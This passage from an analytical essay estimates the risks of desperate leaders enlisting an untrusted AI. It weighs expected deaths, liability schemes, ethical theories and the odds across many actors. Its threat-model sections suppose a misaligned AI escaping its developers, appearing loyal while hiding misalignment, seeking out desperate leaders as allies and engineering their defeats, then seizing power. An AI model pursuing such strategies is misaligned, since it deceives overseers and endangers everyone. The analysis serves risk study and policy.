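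A weaker AI would probably kill more people, because it would have more trouble securing control without killing them. An AI that needs a losing president's drones may be fairly weak. But it might spare people for a while to keep human allies.

The next table shows the expected toll for different values of *t*. The last column uses an arbitrary weight that makes losing control of the future a tenth as bad as dying.

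| Chance of takeover | Everyone dies | Half of all people die on average | Nobody dies, but everyone loses control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.1 billion | 2.05 billion | equivalent to 410 million deaths |
| 5% | 410 million | 205 million | equivalent to 41 million deaths |
| 0.1% | 8.2 million | 4.1 million | equivalent to 820,000 deaths |
| 1 in a billion | 8 | 4 | equivalent to about 1 death |

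The expected death toll is proportional to *t*, the takeover risk. In the first column, engineers who cut that risk from 50% to 5% prevent about 3.7 billion expected deaths if the leader would have empowered the AI anyway. If the leader accepts only because the risk is lower, their work adds 410 million expected deaths.

The leader gains 0.18 of a life on average. For the toll to be smaller, *t* would have to be below about 1 in 46 billion if everyone died, or 1 in 4.6 billion in the last column. No amount of testing in three weeks could show that *t* is that low.

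### Who might want the gamble

Some of the president's own people may also have an interest in empowering the AI. Suppose the rebels would kill a particular citizen with probability *r* if they won. Without the AI, the rebels win 98% of the time, so the citizen's risk of death is 0.98*r*. With the AI, the rebels win 75% of the time and an AI takeover kills everyone 5% of the time, so the risk is 0.75*r* + 0.05. The citizen is safer with the AI if *r* is above about 22%.

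| Who | Chance of death without the AI | Chance of death with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The president, or a citizen the rebels would certainly kill | 98% | 80% |
| A citizen the rebels would leave alone | 0% | 5% |
| A rebel commander the president would execute | 2% | 25% |
| Someone in a neutral country | 0% | 5% |

A neutral country might gain a little if it trades with the president's government or fears an influx of refugees, but hardly enough to justify a 5% chance of death for everyone in it. Future generations have even less to gain, since somebody else will be ruling the president's country by the time they are born. Extinction would prevent them from existing, and Redwood Research expects that even a takeover with survivors would make the long-run future much worse. The exceptions are the descendants of people the rebels would kill, because those descendants will never be born if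 the massacre happens.

Suppose the rebels intend to massacre ten million people. On average, enlisting the AI would save 1.8 million of them but kill about 410 million people elsewhere. With the same chance of winning, it would save more people than it killed only if *t* were below about 1 in 4,500. Even then, everyone else would have to trust the president's word that a massacre was coming, and a president who wants permission to enlist the AI has reason to exaggerate.

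### What a planner would count

A leader who does fear a takeover can still ignore most of the harm. Tan compares each side in a two-player race with a social planner, an imaginary decision-maker who adds up both sides' gains and losses. The planner deploys only if

π*V* − 2(1 − π)*D* − *I* > 0

where *V* is the prize and the other values are those of the earlier example: a chance of safety π of 0.6, a catastrophe loss *D* of 500 for each side and a deployment cost *I* of 10.

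| Who decides | Catastrophe loss that affects the choice | Prize needed to justify deploying |
|---|---|---|
| A side that expects its rival to deploy otherwise | None, because it cancels out | 17 |
| A side that could end the race by holding back | Its own 500 | 350 |
| The planner | Both sides' losses, 1,000 | 683 |

The middle row shows that a side can fully account for its own ruin and still deploy too soon, because it ignores the other side's. The planner also counts the prize only once, whoever wins it. In the civil war, the president's extra chance of victory comes largely from the rebels, whose chance falls from 98% to 75%.

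But the planner's total covers only the two competitors. If eight neutral countries also lost 500 each, the total loss would be 5,000 and the prize would have to exceed 3,350.

#### Making the gambler pay first

Tan proposes making a side liable if it deploys an unsafe AI. For that side to choose as the planner would, the liability has to be 2*D*, or 1,000 in the example. A liability of 500, the harm to the other side, would be enough for a side that could end the race by holding back. But a side that expects its rival to deploy also ignores its own loss of 500, so the liability has to account for both losses.

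No court could collect the money after a takeover, so Tan wants each side to hand over a deposit before it deploys, either to an independent custodian or through a catastrophe bond. A side that deployed without an independent safety certificate would lose its deposit even if no disaster followed. Tan adds that nobody can reliably tell beforehand whether a failure would be survivable, so a penalty that discourages survivable failures should discourage fatal ones too.

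Tan admits that no company or state could deposit twice the cost of global ruin. Smaller deposits would still help, perhaps more than Tan's model implies. In the model, a side that deploys pays only if its AI proves unsafe, and with a prize of 100, a liability of 125 is enough to deter it. Tan actually proposes that a side lose its deposit for any uncertified deployment, in which case a deposit of 50 is enough for the same prize. But the deposit has to grow with the prize, and at a prize of 1,000 it would have to be 590.

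A deposit would do little to restrain the president. The rebels are about to capture the treasury anyway, so he is another injurer who can't pay. Tan concedes that a side facing total defeat might be willing to lose its deposit, and so also proposes guaranteeing the loser a share of the prize. In the example, that share would have to be about 49% to match the planner's choice. An offer of exile works in much the same way, by guaranteeing the president something if he loses.

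In other dangerous industries, too, the people who create a risk are separate from the people who suffer from it. Passengers don't design aircraft, but mandatory standards, enforcement and liability push those who do to build them safely. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, found the same separation for AI. The experts gave most of the responsibility to developers, governments and regulators, but comparable rules and penalties for holding them to it are new or missing. A farmer in a neutral country who is endangered by the president's gamble has nobody to sue, and would probably never hear about it.

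### When the AI stays loyal

Enlisting an AI can endanger other people even if it never betrays the president, because other governments may do the same. Tan warns that a side which learns its rival is close to deploying an AI may release an unsafe one of its own in self-defence. The rebels might do this within days if their spies find out that an AI is flying the drones.

Later imitators would also have misleading evidence. They could study cases in which the AI saved a government or failed harmlessly, but nobody would be free to study one that ended in a permanent global takeover. Even if each attempt had a one-in-three chance of ending that way, every case on record would look safe.

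After the victory, the AI still controls the drones, the military network and much of the treasury. The president may want to leave it that way, since generals sometimes plot and the AI so far has not. But engineers will update the system, and a disloyal new version would inherit all that control. Hackers might also steal it. If the chance of losing control in one of these ways is 1% a year, it adds up to almost 10% over ten years. The AI wins in only 20% of cases, so this adds about two percentage points to the original 5%.

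The population also loses some protection against the president. Rulers normally need soldiers and officials, who can refuse an order or change sides. A president whose drones and ministries are run by an AI needs far fewer soldiers and officials, and could become much harder to remove.

### Is it ever right to impose such a risk?

The simplest way to judge the gamble is to compare expected deaths, which has the merit of counting every life equally. Enlisting an untrusted AI can sometimes be justified by this measure. On the numbers above, it would save lives on average if the enemy would otherwise kill more than about 1.8 billion people.

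The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) describes two reasonable attitudes that this method rules out. Some people are especially wary of large disasters and would rather accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of one death than a 1 in 100,000 chance of fifty, although the second means fewer deaths on average. They should find a 5% chance of extinction worse than the average of 410 million deaths suggests, which weakens the president's case. Others think it unfair to leave one person in great danger when many could share it. They would rather expose a hundred people to a 1% risk of death each than one person to a 90% risk, even though slightly more people die on average. This attitude supports the president, who faces a 98% risk.

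#### Comparing people one at a time

Contractualists judge an action by whether anyone affected could reasonably object to it, and some of them refuse to add up different people's objections. On this view, if we compare everyone's prospects before the gamble, the president has the strongest objection, however many outsiders there are. Refusing the AI lowers the president's chance of survival by 18 percentage points, while accepting it lowers each outsider's chance by only 5.

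This may be the best argument that the gamble is fair, but it justifies too much. By the same reasoning, an ambulance driver could expose every pedestrian on the route to a 5% chance of death to give one patient an extra 18% chance of living. The article *Risk Ethics* points out that most people find it unacceptable to drive with a 1 in 10 chance of hitting a pedestrian, but acceptable if the chance is 1 in a billion. The president's 5% is half the first figure and 50 million times the second.

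Other contractualists judge by what actually happens to people. On their view, anyone who dies in the takeover has an objection as strong as the president's. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* considers what both versions imply about compensating the victims of risky but useful activities. A takeover would probably make such compensation impossible.

#### A right not to be put at risk

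Rights-based views best explain why it matters that nobody asked the outsiders to consent to the risk. If people have a right not to be killed, they plausibly have some right not to be exposed to a risk of being killed. The philosopher Robert Nozick asked how small a risk would still violate that right. If any risk does, nobody may drive through a town, because driving always carries some risk of killing someone.

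*A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) examines two ways out, one of which is a threshold below which a risk violates no right. Nozick thought any such threshold hard to defend, because stealing even a penny violates someone's rights. But a 5% chance of death is above any threshold people would be likely to accept. If *t* were 1 in a billion, a threshold might permit the gamble, but the eight expected deaths would still count against it.

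The other solution lets people override the right if they compensate those they endanger. Paying everyone on Earth $1,000 would cost $8.2 trillion, far more than a dying regime could raise. Even that would be very poor compensation, since $1,000 for a 5% chance of death values a life at $20,000.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson suggests that people may impose risks on one another as part of a fair exchange. You may endanger me by driving because I may do the same to you, and we both benefit from a society with cars. A rule that let leaders facing ruin enlist AI systems would offer most people no such exchange, because they have no army to hand over but would bear the risk every time a leader used the rule.

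#### Self-defence

The president could also appeal to self-defence. Rebels fighting a just war against a murderous government might be entitled to defeat it, but it is hard to see why they would need to shoot a president they had already captured. So suppose the president may use force to avoid execution.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) applies different tests to harming attackers and harming bystanders, a distinction it credits to Jeff McMahan. One innocent person may perhaps kill a whole gang of attackers to survive. But bystanders have done nothing to lose their right not to be harmed, so the good achieved must be considerably greater than any harm to them. Killing one bystander to save one victim fails this test, and exposing billions of people to a 5% risk to save one president fails it by far more.

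Some philosophers, including Jonathan Quong, argue that people may give their own lives extra weight even when this means harming others. For 0.18 of a life to outweigh 410 million expected deaths, the president would have to count their own life as worth about 2.3 billion others. Even if a weight of a million were acceptable, *t* would have to be below about 1 in 46,000. Critics ask why this permission wouldn't let a starving person eat a baby, and defenders have added principles that limit whom people may harm.

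Self-defence must also be necessary. A president who can still take the villa abroad doesn't need the AI. This is less clear if the president turned down the villa last month and can no longer have it. Philosophers discuss a similar case in which a victim destroys a stun gun and can then stop an attacker only by shooting him dead. Many would say a victim who destroyed the stun gun deliberately can't call the shooting necessary.

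Defending ten million people from a massacre is a much better reason to empower the AI than saving one president, but some of those people may not want to be defended this way. According to the philosopher Jonathan Parry, when people validly refuse rescue, a rescuer can't use the benefit to them to justify harming others. If half of the ten million would rather face the rebels than risk an AI takeover, the president may count only 0.9 million expected lives saved instead of 1.8 million.

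#### Supreme emergencies

Michael Walzer's idea of a "supreme emergency" comes closest to permitting a gamble like this. Walzer held that a nation fighting a just war may attack enemy civilians indiscriminately if this is necessary to avoid an imminent and morally disastrous defeat (Lund 2011, *Reconsidering “Supreme Emergencies”*). Lund defends the exemption as a very narrow one. A people facing extermination might meet all its conditions, but a president facing only a firing squad would not. The exemption also concerns only enemy civilians, whereas an AI takeover would threaten neutral countries and future generations as well.

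The president might reply that bombing a city kills civilians on purpose, whereas nobody wants the takeover. Neu argues in *The supreme emergency of war* that Walzer makes too much of this difference, and that leaders who foresee that their actions will kill innocent people already face a supreme emergency, even if they don't intend the deaths.

*Reflections on “Supreme Emergency”* also considers the possibility that the exemption applies to both sides. If so, rebels who expected the president to massacre their villages could justify empowering an AI of their own in the same way.

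#### May outsiders stop the president?

If the gamble is unjustified, the people it endangers have a strong case for using force to prevent it, even if the president isn't wicked. McMahan argues that a careful driver whose car goes out of control can lose the right not to be harmed, because the driver knowingly chose a risky activity. Enlisting an untrusted AI is much riskier than driving.

Outsiders must also respect the limits on self-defence. Bombing the building that houses the AI could kill engineers who had no say in the decision, as well as families living nearby. If an engineer can stop the handover by withholding a password, or saboteurs can stop it by cutting the power, outsiders are not justified in bombing the building.

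## The chance that at least one desperate actor does it

An engineer who withholds a password protects the world from only one president. Other leaders will face ruin next year, and outsiders escape this danger only if all of those leaders refuse to enlist an untrusted AI. Even if each leader will probably refuse, the chance that all of them refuse can be small.

### Combining many small chances

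Suppose two leaders decide independently, and one has a 10% chance of enlisting an AI and the other a 20% chance. The chance that both abstain is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, which leaves a 28% chance that at least one goes ahead. For *n* actors with chances *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the same reasoning gives

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

An actor enlists an AI only if the actor faces ruin, has access to an AI that could change the outcome, and is willing to give it power, and the AI accepts. Each *p* is the product of the chances of these four conditions, each assuming that the earlier ones hold. The chance of willingness therefore applies only to actors who face ruin and have access, and they may be far more willing than leaders in general.

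The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose 40 actors around the world face ruin each year. Each has a 0.1 chance of access, a 0.1 chance of being willing and a 0.2 chance that the AI accepts, which makes *p* 0.002, or 1 in 500. The chance that at least one of the 40 enlists an AI is 1 − 0.998⁴⁰, or about 7.7% a year. Over ten years, with 40 new actors each year, it is 55%.

Small errors in the inputs change this result greatly. If each of the three chances is half as large as assumed, the ten-year figure falls to under 10%, and if each is twice as large, it rises to 99.8%. Nobody can currently estimate any of the three to within a factor of two.

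### When everyone depends on the same AI

The 55% also assumes that access to a suitable AI is independent for every actor in every year. Suppose instead that there is a one in ten chance that such an AI becomes available to everyone and stays available, and that otherwise none exists during the decade. If it exists, each actor has a 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 chance of enlisting it, and at least one of the 400 almost certainly will. The chance that at least one actor enlists it within ten years is therefore about 10%.

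Each actor's chance is still 1 in 500, and the average number of enlistments in the decade is still 0.8. When access is independent, the chance of at least one enlistment is slightly more than half. When access is shared, the enlistments cluster, with a 90% chance of none and a 10% chance of about eight.

The AI may also accept in every case or in none, because many actors could be dealing with copies of one model. The next table keeps the average at 0.8 throughout.

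| What all the actors share | At least one enlistment in a year | At least one in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.7% | 55% |
| Access | 5.5% | 10% |
| Whether the AI accepts | 6.6% | 20% |
| Both | 2% | 2% |

Dependence matters this much only when it connects all the actors. Suppose the same 40 rulers stay in danger for the whole decade, and each is either willing throughout or unwilling throughout. If their decisions are otherwise independent, the ten-year chance falls only from 55% to 52%, because one ruler's unwillingness doesn't affect the other 39.

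Access probably falls somewhere between the extremes. For example, two leaders may both know of a suitable AI when only one has the computers to run it. The 10% figure is reassuring only while nobody knows whether such an AI will exist. Once one is available to everyone, under the same assumptions, at least one leader will almost certainly enlist it.

### How many actors face ruin

The Uppsala Conflict Data Program counted 65 conflicts involving at least one state in 2025, the most since its records began in 1946 (Uppsala University, *UCDP*, 2026). Eight were between states, up from two in 2023. Thirteen were wars, the most since 1992. The programme classes a conflict as a war if it causes at least 1,000 battle-related deaths in a year.

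Some of these 65 conflicts involve the same leaders. Rustad (2026), in *Conflict trends*, an overview for the Peace Research Institute Oslo, finds that they took place in 35 countries, and the German broadcaster DW notes that Israel alone was fighting in Gaza, Syria, Lebanon, Iran and Yemen. But the 65 leave out another 75 conflicts in which no state took part, such as fighting between armed gangs, whose leaders may also expect to die if they lose.

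Coups add to the number of desperate actors. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, lists 472 successful coups and 408 failed attempts between 1945 and early 2026, or about 11 a year in total, plus 281 conspiracies. Powell and Thyne, political scientists who maintain another widely used list, count only open attempts by people inside the state, and treat a coup as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a dissertation that uses their data, counts 245 removals by coup between 1950 and 2024, or about three a year.

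The Archigos dataset of Goemans and colleagues records 577 irregular removals of leaders and another 72 removals by foreign states over 130 years, or about five a year in all.

An estimate of 40 desperate actors is possible but generous. Both sides of 11 coup attempts and the losing side of 13 wars add up to 35, and a few gang or militia leaders could supply the rest. But some wars have no clear loser in a given year, some people appear in both lists, and most leaders overthrown in a coup live through it. Plotters whose coup has already failed may be in prison, with no army left to offer an AI.

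With only five actors a year, the ten-year chance falls from 55% to 9.5% if access is independent, but from 10% to 6.4% if access is shared. An accurate count of actors therefore matters much less if a suitable AI would be available to everyone.

Several actors may also face ruin at the same time. DW's *How Africa can halt the 'new wave' of coups* (2025) reports that soldiers overthrew the governments of Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau and attempted a coup in Benin within eight weeks in late 2025. AllAfrica's *Coup Contagion?* suggests that plotters are copying others' success. If leaders similarly copied the first one to enlist an untrusted AI successfully, more enlistments would follow, but the chance of a first one would stay the same.

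### Who could get hold of a capable AI

Few of these 40 actors could order a leading AI company to help them. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects as the people most likely to use advanced AI to seize control of a state. It focuses on AI that surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computer systems.

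Forethought, a research organisation, expects fewer people to have access to the strongest AI systems. Rising costs may leave fewer developers, and a government might merge the remaining ones into a single project. Developers already use new models internally for months before releasing them, and they will probably keep the best hacking and weapons-design abilities from the public. Once AI systems do most of the research, fewer employees will need access. Chief executives and heads of state could still demand access for themselves, citing productivity or national security.

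This would exclude most besieged presidents, but it would leave the strongest AI with people whom few others can restrain. Such people rarely face ruin, but a head of state who expects prison after leaving office might, and so might an official caught planning a coup. The official would need only a small force. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other units from intervening. If robots replaced those battalions, the plotters wouldn't need to persuade soldiers to join them.

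Facing ruin can also make access easier. An army normally tests a new system for years before trusting it with weapons. But Forethought warns that when militaries believe they face an existential threat, deploying poorly vetted AI may seem "a lesser evil". The 0.1 figure for the chance of access may therefore be too low for governments that are losing wars, which are also the most likely to be willing.

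In most of Forethought's scenarios, the AI stays loyal to whoever staged the coup, but Forethought also considers AI that only appears loyal. A coup that relied on such AI might succeed until the AI systems took power for themselves. Forethought thinks people are less likely to use obviously misaligned systems. If so, the systems most likely to find a willing partner are either loyal or good at hiding that they aren't.

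#### What open-weight models change

Publishing a model's weights can't be undone. If an open-weight model were capable enough to change the outcome of a war, access to it would therefore be common and permanent, as in the shared example. The president's engineers could also remove the model's safeguards, which would make the AI more likely to accept.

However, the rebels could download the same model, and the president would then gain less from it. Suppose this cuts the AI's chance of saving the president from 20% to 5%. With a takeover risk of 5%, the break-even value of *k* falls from 3.6 to 0.6, so many leaders who would have accepted would now refuse. Forethought makes a similar point about coups: when everyone has powerful AI, different groups can keep one another in check. This protection is weaker if the president expects the rebels' copy to take over anyway.

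Forethought recommends sharing general planning and strategy abilities widely, ideally with the public, so that no small group has them to itself. That would make an AI-enabled coup harder, but it could also give more desperate actors access to a useful AI. Sharing the most dangerous abilities only with several independent overseers, such as a legislature and outside auditors, would avoid much of this problem, because few of those people face ruin.

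### The leader who most overrates the gamble

Even if leaders all cared equally about a takeover, they would disagree about how likely one was. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, model a group in which any member can act alone. Each member estimates the action's value with an independent random error. If the action is harmful, most members see this and hold back, but the larger the group, the more likely it is that at least one will overrate the action and carry it out.

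If each person has a chance *p* of wrongly judging the action worthwhile, the chance that at least one of *N* people does so is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

In one example, an action's harm equals the typical error in people's estimates of its value. One person alone would wrongly go ahead about 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50%, and with 40 it is 99.9%.

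For example, many people could have released European rabbits in Australia, but Thomas Austin, a landowner there, was the one who thought that a few could do little harm. He released them in 1859, and they multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

Joseph Rotblat's decision was closer to the president's. In 1939 Rotblat, a Polish physicist, realised that splitting uranium might produce an explosion of unprecedented power, and at first he decided to tell nobody. After war broke out, he told colleagues because he feared that Germany was working on a bomb. Bostrom et al. credit this disclosure with starting Britain's atomic bomb project. Rotblat later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

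Everyone in their model wants what is best for the group, while a desperate leader often does not. Still, an error about the AI can have the same effect. Suppose a system has a 50% takeover risk and a 20% chance of saving any leader who enlists it. A doomed leader with a *k* of 1 should refuse, but will accept if they wrongly estimate the risk at less than 18%. If one leader in 20 makes an error that large, the chance that at least one of 40 accepts is 87%. Differences in *k* raise the chance further, since some leaders would accept even with an accurate estimate.

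Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people who know they are in this situation should demand stronger evidence before acting. In another example, most actions are about as likely to help as to harm. A lone decision-maker should then act whenever they estimate that the net benefit is above zero, but if four people could each act, each should do so only if their estimate is at least as large as the typical error. The president could likewise ask why other leaders had refused the same AI.

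This advice would be more useful to a president who fears a takeover for the country's sake, and so has good reason to correct an optimistic estimate, than to one with a *k* of 0. A president with a *k* of 0 would still choose the AI even if the estimate of its chance of success fell from 20% to 10%, because the army's chance is only 2%.

Bostrom and colleagues also propose that groups vote or defer to laws and shared institutions. They admit that lone actors have sometimes done a great deal of good, as when Daniel Ellsberg leaked secret documents about the Vietnam War. People may remember the successes better than the failures, though, and a mistaken leak is easier to recover from than an AI takeover.

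The curse works in the opposite direction when any member of a group can block an action. Suppose five officials each hold part of a password, all five must cooperate to enlist the AI, and each has a 30% chance of refusing. The chance that all five cooperate is 17%. The president may replace officials who refuse, but that takes time.

### An AI that looks for desperate allies

An AI system seeking human allies could study news reports, intercepted messages and troop movements to find the leaders closest to ruin, instead of waiting for a leader to approach it. If it did, an estimate of the danger based on how the average leader would act would be too low.

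Suppose the 40 actors have an average chance of 10% of accepting an offer. Each might have a 10% chance of accepting, or four might be certain to accept and the other 36 certain to refuse. In the second case, an AI that approached one actor at random would have a 10% chance of success, while one that could identify the four would always succeed.

Each offer is also risky for the AI, because a leader who refuses may warn other governments. Suppose each refusal carries a 20% chance of a warning that ends the AI's search. If the AI approaches leaders who each have a 10% chance of accepting, it has about a 36% chance of finding an ally before a warning stops it. If it approaches only leaders with an 80% chance of accepting, its chance of success rises to about 95%. Being able to recognise desperation would therefore help a weak AI even more than being able to contact many governments.

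An AI could also make a leader desperate. For example, it might pass an army's plans to rebels and then offer to save the president from the resulting defeat. The president wouldn't have to be facing ruin beforehand, so counting wars and coups could miss some of the people at risk.

When a misaligned AI escapes its developers and seeks allies, two of the earlier chances depend on the AI itself, because it gives potential allies access and has already decided to accept. In the shared example, searching could bring the chance of at least one enlistment close to 100% in the decades when such an AI exists. It could not raise the overall chance above 10%, because the search can't happen without such an AI.

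### Why the chance may be much lower

Most desperate actors may have little that an AI could use to gain lasting power. A militia leader with 300 fighters and no data centre is one example, and many governments on the list may be others. If only two of the 40 actors each year control enough drones, computers or industry, the ten-year chance, assuming independence, falls from 55% to about 4%. This reasoning is weaker if an AI can start with a small ally and use it to reach a larger one.

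Outside powers also rescue some governments before they become desperate enough to gamble. In Benin in December 2025, regional security forces and the Nigerian Air Force helped defeat a coup attempt, according to the military magazine ADF. *Inside the 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger's ruling junta* (Asadu, 2026) describes how Russian troops helped loyal soldiers put down a mutiny in Niger's capital that August.

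Outsiders could see that something was wrong in both cases, because Benin's plotters announced their takeover on state television and the mutineers in Niger fought through the night. A president could enlist an AI without a broadcast or any fighting. But if strong powers discovered and stopped 90% of enlistments before the AI gained control, the chance of at least one successful enlistment in ten years would fall from 55% to 7.7% with independent access. With shared access it would fall only from 10% to 5.5%, because so many leaders would try to enlist the AI in any decade when it existed.

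Developers may also guard the most capable systems well enough that leaders facing ruin seldom get access to AI strong enough to save them, or they may learn to make these systems loyal. A loyal AI might refuse to help a besieged president because its developers forbid it, or it might help and then return control after the war. Neither outcome would be an AI takeover, though a ruler who no longer needs human soldiers could still be dangerous.

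An AI that needs help from a losing president may be too weak to take over even if it is misaligned. The next table uses an assumed 5% risk of takeover per enlistment and the original 40 actors a year.

| What all the actors share | At least one enlistment in ten years | A takeover in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 55% | 3.9% |
| Access | 10% | 3.3% |
| Access, and whether the AI is loyal | 10% | 0.5% |

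Sharing access makes it much less likely that any enlistment happens in a given decade, but it hardly changes the chance of a takeover. When each enlistment carries only a small risk, the chance of a takeover depends mostly on the average number of enlistments, which is 0.8 in every row. The last row is different because the actors all use copies of one AI, which has a 95% chance of being loyal to all of them and a 5% chance of betraying all of them, so eight enlistments carry the same 5% risk as one.
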